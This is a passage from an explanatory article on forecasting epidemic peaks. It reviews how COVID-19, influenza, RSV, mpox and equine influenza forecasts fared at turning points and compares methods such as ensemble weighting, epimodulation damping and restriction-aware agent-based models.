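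Splitting results by phase can reintroduce selection bias. If the phases are defined from later data, the "peak" phase contains only slowdowns that turned into peaks. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting forecasts by outcome is enough to bias the comparison. Srivastava and colleagues' results for changing trends have the same weakness, because they defined those trends from the actual counts. Results split by phase are still useful for finding where a method fails, but they are a poor basis for choosing a model because nobody knows the phase for certain at the time. In *Retrospective evaluation of short-term forecast performance of ensemble sub-epidemic frameworks*, a smooth statistical curve did best while mpox cases were rising, and a sum of overlapping growth curves did best around the peak. A forecaster would need to know that the peak had arrived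 to use that result.

The remedy is to group forecasts by what was known when they were made, for example by taking all forecasts from weeks when the growth rate had fallen to half its maximum. Lerch and colleagues also recommend grouping by the forecast itself. The modeller takes every forecast that gave at least a 50% chance of a peak within four weeks and counts how many were followed by a peak within that time.

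If high counts matter most, the modeller can raise every forecast and outcome below a chosen level, such as 100 cases, to that level before scoring. Weeks in which both are below 100 then score zero, but a forecast of 180 followed by 60 cases still has an error of 80 (180 minus 100). Bosse and colleagues note that a score stays proper under any such change if the modeller applies the same change to forecasts and outcomes and chooses it without using the outcome.

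A model refitted every week through a plateau may predict an immediate fall each time, as the parabola did in the training-window example. The modeller should count both the weeks with a false alarm and the separate episodes, because eight wrong weeks in one plateau are a less serious failure than wrong forecasts in eight plateaus. There should also be a time limit, so that a forecast isn't counted as correct because a peak came six months later. *DESA* (2025), a software package that uses school absences to detect the start of flu epidemics, evaluates alerts by whether they come too early to be relevant or too late to be useful. It ignores alerts after its reference date, which is reasonable for the start of a season. But a late alarm about a peak may be a forecast of a fall just before cases rise again, so the test should continue through the renewed rise.

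## How peak forecasts have done

Since 2020, several projects have collected forecasts from many research groups before anyone knew the outcome, and stored them unchanged. Most ask for weekly counts one to four weeks ahead, not a peak date, so the forecasts' accuracy at peaks depends on when the predicted curves turned down and how high they rose.

### Germany's winter of 2024–2025

The newest results, published in November 2026, cover Germany. Research groups ran eight models in real time for two indicators, visits to general practitioners for acute respiratory infections and hospital admissions for severe ones. Most models beat simple benchmarks, and their forecast ranges were well calibrated overall. But many models predicted a downturn too early and gave curves that were too flat. For severe infections, forecasts turned down in late January, but admissions did not do so until mid-February.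 A combined forecast was among the best but did not consistently beat the individual models.

Some of the flatness in forecasts comes from the way forecasters summarise uncertainty. The central forecast for each week is usually the median of that week's possible outcomes. Suppose a wave is certain to peak at 100 admissions a week, but the peak is equally likely to fall in any of weeks 3 to 7. Admissions are 80 one week before or after the peak, 50 at two weeks, 30 at three weeks and 20 at four weeks.

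| If the peak falls in | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 | Week 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 3 | 100 | 80 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Week 4 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Week 5 | 50 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Week 6 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| Week 7 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
| Median | 50 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 50 |

Every possible wave reaches 100, but the weekly median peaks at 80 and stays there for three weeks. A hospital that planned for 80 would be short of beds in the peak week. To forecast the height of the peak, a modeller should take the highest value in each simulated wave and then the median of those values, which here is 100.

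The German forecasts probably turned early partly because some models learn the usual timing of a winter wave from earlier years, and so predict a downturn too soon when a wave is late. Waves with unusual shapes are also hard to forecast. In a retrospective test on an earlier German season, models that were well calibrated up to four weeks ahead struggled with a double peak.

### Peak dates and sizes in the US winter of 2025–2026

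US flu admissions began to rise in mid-November 2025 and peaked at more than 40,000 in the week to 27 December. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) scored 39 models that had submitted at least 75% of the requested forecasts. The FluSight ensemble, which CDC uses in its public messages, came seventh. Its 50% and 95% ranges were too low during the rise in late December and too high during the fall in mid-January.

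Forecast ranges are often too narrow. The *season summary 2025* from Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, found that most flu models' 95% ranges contained too few outcomes. Only about a quarter of forecasters had 50% ranges that contained between 40% and 60% of outcomes.

Some forecasters did name peak dates. Metaculus' *When will the maximum weekly rate of new hospital admissions* (2025) asked for the peak week of three diseases, and 15 people had answered by October 2025. Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26* (2025) gave a peak date for the three diseases combined. The observed dates in the table come from CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*.

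| Peak in hospital admissions | Crowd forecast, October 2025 | Observed, week ending | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 13 January | 27 December | About 2½ weeks late |
| COVID-19 | 3 January | 3 January | None |
| RSV (respiratory syncytial virus) | 1 January | 21 February | About 7 weeks early |
| All three combined | 12 January | 3 January | About 1 week late |

RSV had typically peaked in December or January in earlier seasons, so the crowd's date was a sensible guess. It was wrong because the season was unusual. Four dates from one winter are too few to judge the method, but the RSV error was in the same direction as the German one.

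Forecasts of peak size were more accurate for the combined total than for individual diseases. The crowd expected a combined peak of 17.4 admissions per 100,000 people, with a range of 14.7 to 20.9, and the actual peak was 16.6. In August 2025, CDC expected the combined peak to be within 20% of the previous season's 19.5, which was also right. But it expected the COVID-19 peak to be similar to or higher than the previous season's 4.2, and the actual peak was 2.0. The combined forecast was still right because influenza caused most of the admissions in the peak week. CDC also counts its RSV outlook of "within 20%" as correct, although the published rates of 3.0 and 3.9 differ by 23%.

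CDC's scenario model for COVID-19 gave a median peak date of 10 January, a week after the actual peak, and overestimated the height. The modellers had considered scenarios with and without a new variant that partly escapes immunity. CDC suggests several reasons for the low peak, including immunity from a large summer wave, milder illness and less testing. Winter peaks come at similar times each year, but their height depends on immunity and variants, which were hard to measure in August.

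### COVID-19 cases kept surprising the models

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* covers the largest record of case forecasts, about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases that 24 teams made one to four weeks ahead between August 2020 and December 2021. Ensembles did better than other approaches, and forecasts were generally better for states than for counties. Forecasts were worst when cases were rising or falling fast. The 95% ranges contained fewer than half of the outcomes during the growth of three waves, those of winter 2020, Delta and Omicron. In early winter 2020, for example, the forecasts did not anticipate how fast cases would rise.

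A separate project in Germany and Poland shows how forecasts did at individual turning points. The organisers registered their evaluation plan on 8 October 2020, before the first forecasts, so they could not choose the rules after seeing the results. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2022) covers 15 models and 12 weekly rounds from January to March 2021.

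Poland's third wave peaked in the week to 3 April 2021. On 22 and 29 March, most models and the ensemble predicted a sustained increase. The exceptions were two Polish simulation models, whose teams had expected tighter restrictions. The forecasts that kept rising after cases had begun to fall included those from transmission models, those from models that extend a growth rate, and one based on human judgement. Many models also strongly overshot in Germany, where the wave peaked after the study period.

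Most models also missed the turn from decline to growth. In February 2021 German cases were falling while the more contagious Alpha variant was spreading, and most models forecast a further fall until the rise appeared in the data on 27 February. One model, which extends recent growth or decline county by county, forecast an upturn on 15 February. But it had already predicted turning points earlier in the same decline, so users would have had little reason to trust this forecast. Another model's forecast went from the most optimistic to the most pessimistic in a week, when its team added Alpha on 1 March.

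Bracher and colleagues pooled these rounds with those from autumn 2020 and found that case forecasts were weak beyond two weeks. Four weeks ahead, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained 13 of 19 outcomes in Germany and 10 of 19 in Poland. Its scores three and four weeks ahead were no better than those of a baseline that repeats last week's count. Similar results led the organisers of the US Hub to temporarily suspend their ensemble case forecasts beyond one week.

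### Weighting models by recent accuracy

An untrained ensemble treats all its models equally, while a trained one gives more weight to models that have done well lately. Ray and colleagues compared the two on US forecasts. In the week before a local peak, trained ensembles overshot more than untrained ones for cases, but not for deaths.

The likely reason is that a trained ensemble gives more weight to models that did well during the growth phase, so it favors the fastest-growing forecast just as growth ends. Suppose cases have risen from 100 to 120 in a week. Model A forecast 125 and model B forecast 100, so their errors were 5 and 20. If weights are inversely proportional to errors, A gets 80% and B gets 20%. For the next week, A forecasts 150 and B forecasts 120, but cases fall to 115. Equal weights give a forecast of 135, which is 20 too high, while the trained weights give 144, which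 is 29 too high.

The models' relative accuracy also changed quickly. Some US models went from among the best to among the worst within a few weeks. In the German and Polish project, Bracher and colleagues weighted models by recent scores and found no clear benefit over equal weights, and the weights fluctuated widely. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* (2026), which used forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, found that adding models improved ensembles and made them more stable, while selecting the better models gave no particular advantage.

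Weighting the models made more sense for deaths, because some had performed more consistently than others. The US Hub used an equally weighted median for deaths until November 2021, when it switched to a trained ensemble.

### Why deaths were easier

People who die of COVID-19 usually enter the case count before the death count. A forecaster can therefore use cases as a leading indicator, a series that changes earlier than the one being forecast. In the invented example below, 2% of reported cases die, exactly two weeks after the report.

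| Week | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | – |
| 2 | 15,000 | – |
| 3 | 18,000 | 200 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 300 |
| 5 | Unknown | 360 (forecast) |
| 6 | Unknown | 320 (forecast) |

At the end of week 4, deaths have just risen by 50% and show no sign of slowing, but the case counts imply that deaths will peak in week 5. Forecasting deaths from week 7 onwards requires a forecast of cases, so the advantage of using case counts disappears. The advantage also shrinks if the share of cases who die changes, for example because testing expands.

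In the US evaluation of death forecasts by Cramer and colleagues, 24 of the 28 models used case data as an input. The ensemble was more accurate than every model that contributed to it.

The next table shows how much the ensemble improved on two simple methods in Germany and Poland, calculated from the average scores that Bracher and colleagues report for early 2021. Each figure is the ensemble's WIS relative to the simple method's. "Same trend" extends the latest weekly growth or decline if the last three counts rose or fell steadily, and otherwise predicts a plateau.

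| Compared with | Cases, 1 week | Cases, 2 weeks | Deaths, 1 week | Deaths, 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same count, Germany | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Same trend, Germany | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Same count, Poland | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Same trend, Poland | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

When the forecast horizon lengthened from one week to two, the ensemble's advantage over repeating last week's count shrank for cases and grew for deaths. Comparing the ensemble with an extended trend matters more for turning points. For German cases two weeks ahead, the ensemble was only 13% better than extending the trend, but for deaths it roughly halved the error in both countries. The death forecasts must therefore have captured some of the departures from the trend.

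The ensemble forecasts were still imprecise about dates, and in Germany they predicted changes too early. On 4 January 2021 the ensemble forecast a fall in German deaths, two weeks before the fall began. After an unexpectedly large increase the following week, it forecast a further rise, then went back to forecasting a fall. Holiday reporting probably contributed to these errors, and the organisers had decided in advance to exclude the 4 January forecast for that reason. In late March the ensemble forecast that German deaths would start rising earlier than they did. In Poland it forecast the early March rise on 22 February, but its central forecast did not show how long the rise would last.

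Cases have no comparable leading indicator. Most case forecasts extend the recent trend and change direction only if the modeller expects a change in restrictions, behaviour, immunity or variants. Changes in testing are another source of error.

### England's hospital projections

Hospital admissions follow infections, but English projections of them went wrong at peaks. Between November 2021 and December 2022, when England had four Omicron waves, government and university modellers combined several models with equal weights to project admissions, usually four to six weeks ahead.

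| Peak in admissions | Daily admissions (7-day average) |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2022 | 2,040 |
| 28 March 2022 | 2,116 |
| 10 July 2022 | 1,864 |
| 4 October 2022 | 1,212 |

Manley and colleagues found that the combined projection's errors were largest around peaks when measured in admissions, and around both peaks and troughs on the logarithmic scale. The highest error was in the projection of 5 January 2022, four days after admissions had peaked. The modellers' data usually ended about five days before a projection began, so the modellers had probably not yet seen admissions start to fall. Errors were lower when admissions had just passed a peak, as in the Belgian and Chinese refits from 2020.

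All the models tended to project too many admissions, most of all around peaks. They projected too few at some troughs, but by much less. One reason is that modellers were instructed to assume that nothing would change except immunity. Another is how some models represent transmission. In the University of Manchester's model, the transmission rate changes only when the modeller adds a change point, so the projection continues the latest trend until then.

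The models with the narrowest ranges had the lowest coverage. The combined projection had wider ranges than most and came closer to the intended coverage overall. No model consistently beat it, and only one had a better median relative score. None of the models predicted that the waves would keep recurring every 12 to 15 weeks, which is unsurprising because they projected at most six weeks ahead.

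### Which models turn late and which turn early

Forecasts that put the peak too late came mostly from models that extend recent growth, including time-series models and transmission models that hold the transmission rate at its latest value. These models overshoot at the end of a growth phase, and they overshoot more when cases have been growing faster.

Some forecasts put the peak too early because their models had a peak or a usual peak date built in. The growth curves fitted to the DRC's Ebola counts in July 2026 had to level off, and the RSV forecast followed the usual seasonal timing. These models go wrong when counts are still rising or their growth has only slowed. In Germany, the ensemble forecast a fall in deaths too early for a different reason. It picked up a real signal in the case counts but got the delay between cases and deaths wrong.

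A model that extends the trend usually stops overshooting within a few weeks, as soon as its training window contains the fall. A model with a built-in peak can predict the turn too early at every refit, as the Gompertz curve did in all four checks on the DRC data. Overshoot leads a hospital to keep staff and beds ready for patients who don't come, while a forecast that turns too early leads it to release staff and beds before the busiest weeks.

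*Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* describes the country's first programme of real-time forecasts for COVID-19, influenza and RSV, in winter 2025. The forecasts did reasonably well overall but worst when the growth rate was changing quickly.

### Why some seasons are easier

An unchanged model can score well one winter and badly the next. White and León (2026), in *Forecastability of infectious disease time series*, asked how much of this variation comes from the season itself. They measured how regular the admissions series was using forecastability, a score that can be calculated without a forecasting model.

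The calculation starts with rolling seven-day sums of daily admissions and takes the change from each value to the next. It then splits the series into cycles of different lengths and works out how much of the variation belongs to each frequency. The last step measures how widely the variation is spread, using its entropy, H:

forecastability = 1 − H / log(2π)

Pure noise spreads its variation evenly over all frequencies and scores 0%. A perfect repeating cycle has only one frequency and scores 100%.

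For flu admissions in California, the score ranged from 19.5% in 2021–2022 to 41.6% in 2017–2018. By the formula, a series scores 19.5% if its variation is spread evenly over about 70% of all frequencies, and 41.6% if it is spread evenly over about 47%. A regression on the logarithm of peak weekly admissions accounted for 81% of the variation in the scores, which were about five percentage points higher for each doubling of the peak. The two seasons around the 2009 influenza pandemic scored lower than their size would suggest.

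The score was also higher for larger populations. For US states, each extra point of forecastability was associated with a 0.46% to 0.86% lower relative error for the ensembles, according to AMJ's *Which Disease Seasons Are Hardest to Forecast?*, a news summary of the research. If the same relation held between California's least and most forecastable seasons, the error would differ by about 10% to 17%, a real difference but much smaller than the gap between forecasts made in steady phases and those made at turns. The 2022–2023 flu season did not fit the pattern, and the scores depend on whether the data are daily or weekly.

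The measure is of limited use for predicting when an epidemic will peak. White and León calculated it from whole seasons, so the current season cannot be scored until it ends. The score also hardly depends on timing, because moving an entire wave a month later leaves the mix of frequencies almost unchanged. A smooth season with a very late peak would therefore score well, even though forecasters who relied on the usual date would get the peak wrong.

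### How often models beat the baseline

Despite their trouble at peaks, most models beat the baseline on average in several of these projects, including those covering US COVID-19 cases in 2020–2021 and the German winter of 2024–2025. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) covered 26 European countries over two winters and found that an ensemble beat the baseline in most countries and forecasting rounds. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) and CDC show that US flu admissions were harder to forecast. The table's counts for Germany and Poland come from the published scores of the ten German and nine Polish models that gave full ranges two weeks ahead.

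| Forecasts | Models that beat the baseline |
|---|---|
| US flu admissions, 2021–2022 | 6 of 23 |
| US flu admissions, 2025–2026 | 12 of 39, consistently in all jurisdictions |
| German and Polish COVID-19 cases, early 2021 | 11 of 19 |
| German and Polish COVID-19 deaths, early 2021 | 15 of 19 |

These figures depend partly on the period. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covers October to December 2020, when 13 teams took part. German cases levelled off for several weeks in that period, which made a forecast of no change hard to beat. It was much easier to beat in early 2021, when cases and deaths rose or fell for long stretches. Bracher and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a small set of baselines in advance, including one that extends the trend.

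The no-change baseline is also hard to beat at the top of a wave, when counts change little from week to week. If weekly cases rise from 90 to a peak of 100 and then fall to 92, a no-change forecast made in the peak week is wrong by 8. Extending the latest growth of 11% gives 111, which is wrong by 19.

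## Methods that try to anticipate the turn

Counts from the growth phase of an epidemic are consistent with many peak dates, so a method can predict the date better only by adding other information. That information can come from earlier waves, a theory of how an epidemic runs out of people to infect, a planned restriction, or another data series that changes sooner. Any of these can mislead, and a method that correctly predicts more peaks only because it predicts peaks more often is little better.

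### Damping a forecast as its cases add up

Time-series models overshoot because they extend the latest growth with nothing to slow it. The factor that Gibson and colleagues add to such models, which they call epimodulation, supplies the slowdown. If ŷₖ is the original forecast of new cases k days ahead, the adjusted forecast is

ŷₖ × exp(−θ(ŷ₁ + ŷ₂ + … + ŷₖ))

The sum is the total number of cases forecast up to that day. The formula comes from the SIR model, and θ sets how strongly the accumulated cases reduce new ones.

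Each day the sum grows by that day's original forecast, so the adjustment lowers the daily growth rate by θ times that forecast. If the original forecast grows at a constant rate r, the adjusted forecast peaks when the original reaches about r/θ cases a day. The table gives an invented example with 100 cases today and θ = 0.00025.

| Days ahead | Original forecast, growing 5% a day | Adjusted | Original forecast, flat | Adjusted |
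|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 142 | 114 | 100 | 84 |
| 14 | 201 | 120 | 100 | 70 |
| 28 | 406 | 85 | 100 | 50 |

With growth of 5% a day, the adjusted forecast peaks after about two weeks. But if cases have levelled off and the original forecast is flat, the same θ makes the adjusted forecast halve within four weeks. On a long plateau, the method would therefore predict a fall at every refit.

The modeller estimates θ by rerunning past forecasts and choosing the value that would have given the smallest squared error. A plateau lowers θ only after some forecasts have failed. In a simulated epidemic with two waves, θ stayed at zero until the first wave began to slow, so until then the method gave the same forecasts as the unadjusted model. Gibson and colleagues list this reliance on earlier waves as a limitation for newly emerging diseases. However, UT Austin's *A New Tool for Healthcare Gives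 Better Outbreak Forecasts* reports that the approach could work for Ebola and for pathogens that have yet to emerge.

Gibson and colleagues tested the adjustment on three standard models, using US hospital admissions for COVID-19 from October 2020 to September 2023 and for influenza from January 2022 to May 2023. The table shows how much the adjustment reduced the average error.

| Disease | Model | All forecasts | Largest wave | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
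|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | ARIMA | 10.0% | 19.0% | 3.9% | 12.3% |
| COVID-19 | Exponential smoothing | 12.5% | 23.3% | 5.7% | 15.2% |
| COVID-19 | Smooth curve (spline) | 8.2% | 19.8% | −2.0% | 11.3% |
| Influenza | ARIMA | 17.6% | 23.9% | 7.7% | 20.9% |
| Influenza | Exponential smoothing | 17.7% | 24.4% | 9.6% | 21.2% |
| Influenza | Smooth curve (spline) | 23.2% | 28.2% | 16.0% | 26.5% |

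The gains grow with the horizon, as one would expect if the adjustment mainly removes overshoot. The paper reports no loss of accuracy for any region, period or horizon, but the spline's one-week COVID-19 forecasts got 2% worse. UT Austin reports a best-case gain of 55% at epidemic peaks for the version later published in a journal.

The adjustment cut the error of the US Hub's ensemble by 5.2% overall and by 10.0% around four major peaks. A forecaster doesn't know in advance which weeks lead up to a peak, so 5.2% is the more realistic figure. The effect in other weeks was mostly neutral, which suggests that the method did not add many large false declines, but Gibson and colleagues did not count false turns separately. The training window still matters because it sets the growth rate in the original forecast.

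### A reproduction number that falls along a curve

A renewal model needs an assumption about how Rt will change after the data end. Many versions let it drift up or down at random from its latest value. That works badly if a few people have far more contacts than everyone else, because those people catch the infection early and Rt then drops faster than you would expect from the total number of cases. Mpox spread this way in 2022, mainly among men who have sex with men. By one estimate from British survey data, about 1% of these men have more than 100 partners a year.

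Green, Overton and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes*, built the decline into the model as an S-shaped curve:

Rt = R_floor + (R₀ − R_floor) / (1 + e^(δ(t − T)))

Rt starts near R₀ and ends near R_floor, the level that long-term partnerships sustain once the best-connected people have had the infection. T is the day when half the decline is complete, and δ sets how fast Rt falls. The model also lowers transmission as the total share of people infected rises.

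They tested five models on 160 simulated epidemics and on the 2022 mpox waves in five cities. In each epidemic they made ten forecasts, spaced from the point when 5% of infections had occurred to the point when 95% had. They scored the forecast for the fourth week ahead with the continuous ranked probability score, which the WIS approximates. Lower scores are better.

| Setting | Random walk in cases | Renewal model, Rt drifts at random | Renewal model, Rt drifts downward | Renewal model, S-shaped decline |
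|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 119 | 970 | 158 | 83 |
| London | 66 | 381 | 48 | 28 |
| Madrid | 88 | 474 | 57 | 56 |
| New York | 303 | 1,220 | 295 | 180 |
| San Francisco | 42 | 248 | 20 | 17 |
| Simulated, realistic networks | 294 | 910 | 352 | 125 |
| Simulated, equal numbers of contacts | 429 | 86 | 249 | 400 |

The random walk, which predicts that cases will stay near their latest level, is the simplest of the five models. The model with an S-shaped decline improved on the random walk's score by 30% to 60% in the cities. On the logarithmic scale, its improvement in Madrid was only 3%, and the model with a steady downward drift did better there. The fifth model tied the fall in Rt to the share of people infected. It came second in the realistic simulations but overpredicted badly in most cities, probably because the early counts were too noisy to show how fast Rt was falling.

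In the last row of the table, where everyone has the same number of contacts, the S-shaped decline scored almost five times worse than the ordinary renewal model. The method therefore helps only if the modeller is right that contacts are very uneven.

The S-shaped model also predicted some slowdowns too early. In the realistic simulations, its forecasts from the first few dates tended to be too low. A small number of cases gives little information about when the decline will begin, so these forecasts depend heavily on the modeller's prior assumptions. Green and colleagues did not test other assumptions. They warn that the model would underestimate a resurgence, for example if people became careful and then relaxed, because its Rt can only fall. They could not measure how often this happens because every wave in their test peaked and declined. They fitted the model from a week before the first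 case, which avoids having to choose a start date but works only for a first wave. They also assumed no reporting delays.

A transmission model of the same outbreak came close to predicting the date of the peak weeks in advance. In *The role of vaccination and public awareness in forecasts of Mpox incidence*, fits to British data from late May or mid-June 2022 gave a median peak of about 550 weekly cases among gay, bisexual and other men who have sex with men, in the first week of July. Cases actually peaked at 407 in the week starting 11 July, so the median was about a week early and 35% too high. That is good for a new outbreak, but the early forecasts had wide ranges.

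### A transmission model before and after the peak

Any model in which infection uses up susceptible hosts will eventually produce a peak. *A real-time forecasting framework for emerging infectious diseases affecting animal populations* (Theng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a model puts the peak at the right time, using Australia's 2007 outbreak of equine influenza, which infected horses on more than 9,000 premises. The model simulates spread among the horses on each premises and includes vaccination. It also simulates spread between premises, which depends on distance and the density of horses.

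Forecasts for four regional clusters, made with the data available 3, 5 and 7 weeks after the first detection, were too high in six of 12 cases.

| Cluster | After 3 weeks | After 5 weeks | After 7 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Far too high, before the peak | Slightly too high, peak poorly fitted | Accurate |
| Central Coast, Maitland and Newcastle | Very uncertain | Far too high, before the peak | Far too high, before the peak |
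| Tamworth | Very uncertain | Slightly too high, peak poorly fitted | Slightly too high, peak poorly fitted |
| Hunter Valley | Very uncertain | Not too high | Accurate |

In five of the six, the model also put the peak too late. The errors that Theng and colleagues describe were all in the direction of missing the turn, so the model's successes did not come with false alarms. But it succeeded after the peak had formed, as in the Belgian, Chinese and Italian refits of 2020.

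They suggest that forecasts made before the peak may show what would have happened without the ban on moving horses and other controls, which the model did not fully represent. This explains only part of the error, because the ban began when officials first detected the outbreak, so the model was fitted to counts from after that date. A simple forecast that repeated the latest count was more accurate than the model beyond about half a week in Sydney and about a week in Tamworth. In the Hunter Valley, which never had more than 17 cases a day, the model was more accurate at almost every horizon. The simple forecast benefited partly from chance, because the latest count was still incomplete and therefore too low, which brought the forecast closer to the lower counts that followed as the outbreak declined.

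Theng and colleagues propose that future work either model each policy change or fit only the data since the latest one. The second option leaves a short training window, and therefore noisy estimates, in the weeks when officials most need a forecast.

A transmission model loses its advantage if it assumes that transmission will stay at its latest value. *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation* made this assumption when forecasting 14 days ahead. Neither its model nor a simple time-series model anticipated the turning point, and the simple model did better on every measure around the peak. Modelling transmission may still help over longer horizons. Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026), in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, ran 14 models on 324 simulated series of hospital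 admissions. Transmission models performed better relative to statistical ones at 14 days than at 7. Each model's accuracy also depended on how fast the disease was spreading at the time.

### Neural networks joined to transmission equations

A hybrid model uses a neural network to estimate how transmission changes over time and a transmission model to turn the estimate into cases. *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting* describes EpiNode, a hybrid model that dated a regional flu peak exactly. EpiNode splits the past series into a slow trend, a repeating seasonal cycle and a remainder. Neural networks convert these into rates of transmission, recovery and loss of immunity, which drive an SIRS model (an SIR model in which immunity wears off). Beyond the last data point, EpiNode extends the trend as a straight line and repeats the latest seasonal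 cycle.

Much of its information about the next flu peak therefore comes from the dates of earlier peaks, which a new disease doesn't have. The test used the first 70% of three years of weekly data for training, so the forecast began around September 2024 and covered the following winter. The comparison had no baseline that repeats the previous season, which would have shown how much the neural networks added.

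The paper's simulated epidemics are a better test of whether forecasts with a low average error also predict the peak accurately. In these selected results, errors in the peak's date are in time steps and errors in its height are in shares of the population.

| Transmission in the simulation | Model | RMSE | Error in peak date | Error in peak height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rates | EpiNode | 0.0022 | 0 | −0.005 |
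| Constant rates | Latent ODE | 0.0046 | +2 | −0.009 |
| Constant rates | EARTH | 0.0243 | +126 | −0.028 |
| Constant rates | Neural ODE | 0.0269 | −21 | −0.015 |
| Seasonal rates | EpiNode | 0.0195 | +2 | −0.054 |
| Seasonal rates | EINN-SIRS | 0.0247 | +1 | −0.027 |
| Seasonal rates | LSTM | 0.1310 | 0 | +0.178 |

With constant rates, EARTH had the third-lowest RMSE of nine models but predicted the peak 126 steps late. With seasonal rates, EpiNode had the lowest RMSE, but EINN-SIRS predicted the peak's timing and height more accurately. The LSTM, a neural network without transmission equations, predicted the peak date exactly but was badly wrong about the height. On the real flu data, TimeMixer++ had a higher RMSE than EpiNode but the smallest error in peak height, and it missed the date by only one week.

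EpiNode's average lead is also uncertain. The researchers tuned its settings for each dataset but left the baselines at their defaults. They ended the training data near the start of a new wave, which a forecaster can't do in real time without knowing that a wave is starting. EpiNode did well in two regions with regular seasons and worse in two where peaks changed abruptly in size. It gives no uncertainty ranges, so it can't give a probability that the peak has passed.

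Another approach trains a model on many simulated epidemics before giving it any real data. *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* generates these epidemics from a catalogue of transmission models. It compares the pre-trained model with general-purpose pre-trained forecasters on average error and four epidemic-specific measures, which is the right design for this question. The model's forecasts use only the case series. The paper leaves the use of surveillance reports and government policies, which could signal a coming turn, to future work.

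### Simulating a restriction before it starts

A modeller who expects a restriction can add it to a simulation before it affects case counts. Agent-based models are well suited to this because they simulate individual people and their contacts, so the modeller can remove the contacts that a closure would prevent. The two models that predicted Poland's downturn in spring 2021, MOCOS-agent1 and ICM-agentModel, were agent-based. On 27 March, Poland closed daycare centres, hair salons and sports facilities, among other places. The two teams told Bracher and colleagues that they had predicted a fall because of the expected tightening and possible seasonal effects.

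The table shows the average WIS for Polish cases over the 12 weeks of the study.

| Forecast | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| MOCOS-agent1 | 4,978 | 11,380 |
| ICM-agentModel | 15,824 | 18,098 |
| Ensemble | 4,403 | 16,241 |
| Same count as last week | 9,736 | 22,709 |

Two weeks ahead, MOCOS-agent1 scored 30% better than the ensemble, and Bracher and colleagues attribute the good scores of both models at longer horizons largely to this one turning point. However, its 95% intervals were too narrow and contained only 8 of 12 outcomes. ICM-agentModel looks worse than it was because the organisers gave missing forecasts the worst score of any model.

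The timing of the peak makes it unclear why the forecasts were right. Reported cases usually respond to a restriction after about a week and a half, but cases peaked in the week to 3 April, only a week after the new rules began. The rules can explain why cases kept falling, but earlier measures, the season or reduced testing over Easter probably contributed to the peak.

Such successes are rare because the modeller has to know or guess what the government will do and when, and then estimate the effect. Both Polish teams drew heavily on the country's experience with earlier restrictions, experience that nobody has in the first wave of a new disease. The restriction also has to be what makes cases fall. In Germany, the federal "emergency brake" of April 2021 came too late to explain the fall in cases on its own, so a team that had correctly anticipated it would still have dated the peak too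 late. The causes of that fall remain poorly understood.

One turning point is not enough to estimate how often this method gives false alarms, which would occur whenever a government postpones a restriction or people ignore it. The predicted turn comes from the assumed restriction, so the training window matters less than it does for other methods, but the forecast is also partly a scenario projection.

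### Earlier signals, neighbouring regions and weather

A leading indicator helps only if its lead is longer than the extra time needed to detect a turn in it. In the training-window example, a modeller needed about 8 days of overdispersed counts to exclude the old growth rate. Virus levels in wastewater may turn five days before reported cases, but if their variance relative to the signal is four times that of the counts, the modeller needs about 12 days of them. The modeller then detects the turn only one day earlier than with the counts. Reacting sooner would detect more real turns but also more false ones.

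Bracher and colleagues judged that mobility data, insurance claims and web searches had so far brought modest benefits for short-term case forecasts. They saw more promise in data on variants. Falling cases of one variant can offset rising cases of another, as can happen with districts. If an old variant causes 90 cases a day and is falling by 4% a day, while a new one causes 10 and is growing by 4%, the total falls from 100 to 60 over about four weeks and then rises. A forecaster who sees only the total might conclude that the peak has passed, but one who tracks each variant can estimate when cases will start rising again. Variant data were hard to use in early 2021 because few laboratories sequenced samples. Poland had only 2,271 sequences in the main international database by 29 March.

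Regional curves can also show a turn before the national total does. The county-by-county model that predicted the German upturn of February 2021 was also the first to predict a change of trend in Poland, where it had not raised false alarms in the preceding weeks. But its two-week-ahead case forecasts had a WIS 49% worse than simply repeating last week's count in Germany and 38% worse in Poland, partly because its ranges were far too narrow.

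*Forecasting influenza hospital admissions within English sub-regions using hierarchical generalised additive models* fitted smooth curves to admissions in many areas together. In the winter of 2022–2023, this model detected the national peak sooner than ARIMA and Prophet, a widely used forecasting program, both of which overshot. Its forecast ranges were wider than theirs, so the earlier detection was not simply a result of more confident forecasts. The comparison covers one season with one peak.

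Confirmed cases are the obvious leading indicator for hospital admissions. *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions* tested them for English hospitals and found that they improved the forecasts only in some situations. As with deaths, longer horizons also require a forecast of cases, and its accuracy limits that of the admissions forecast.

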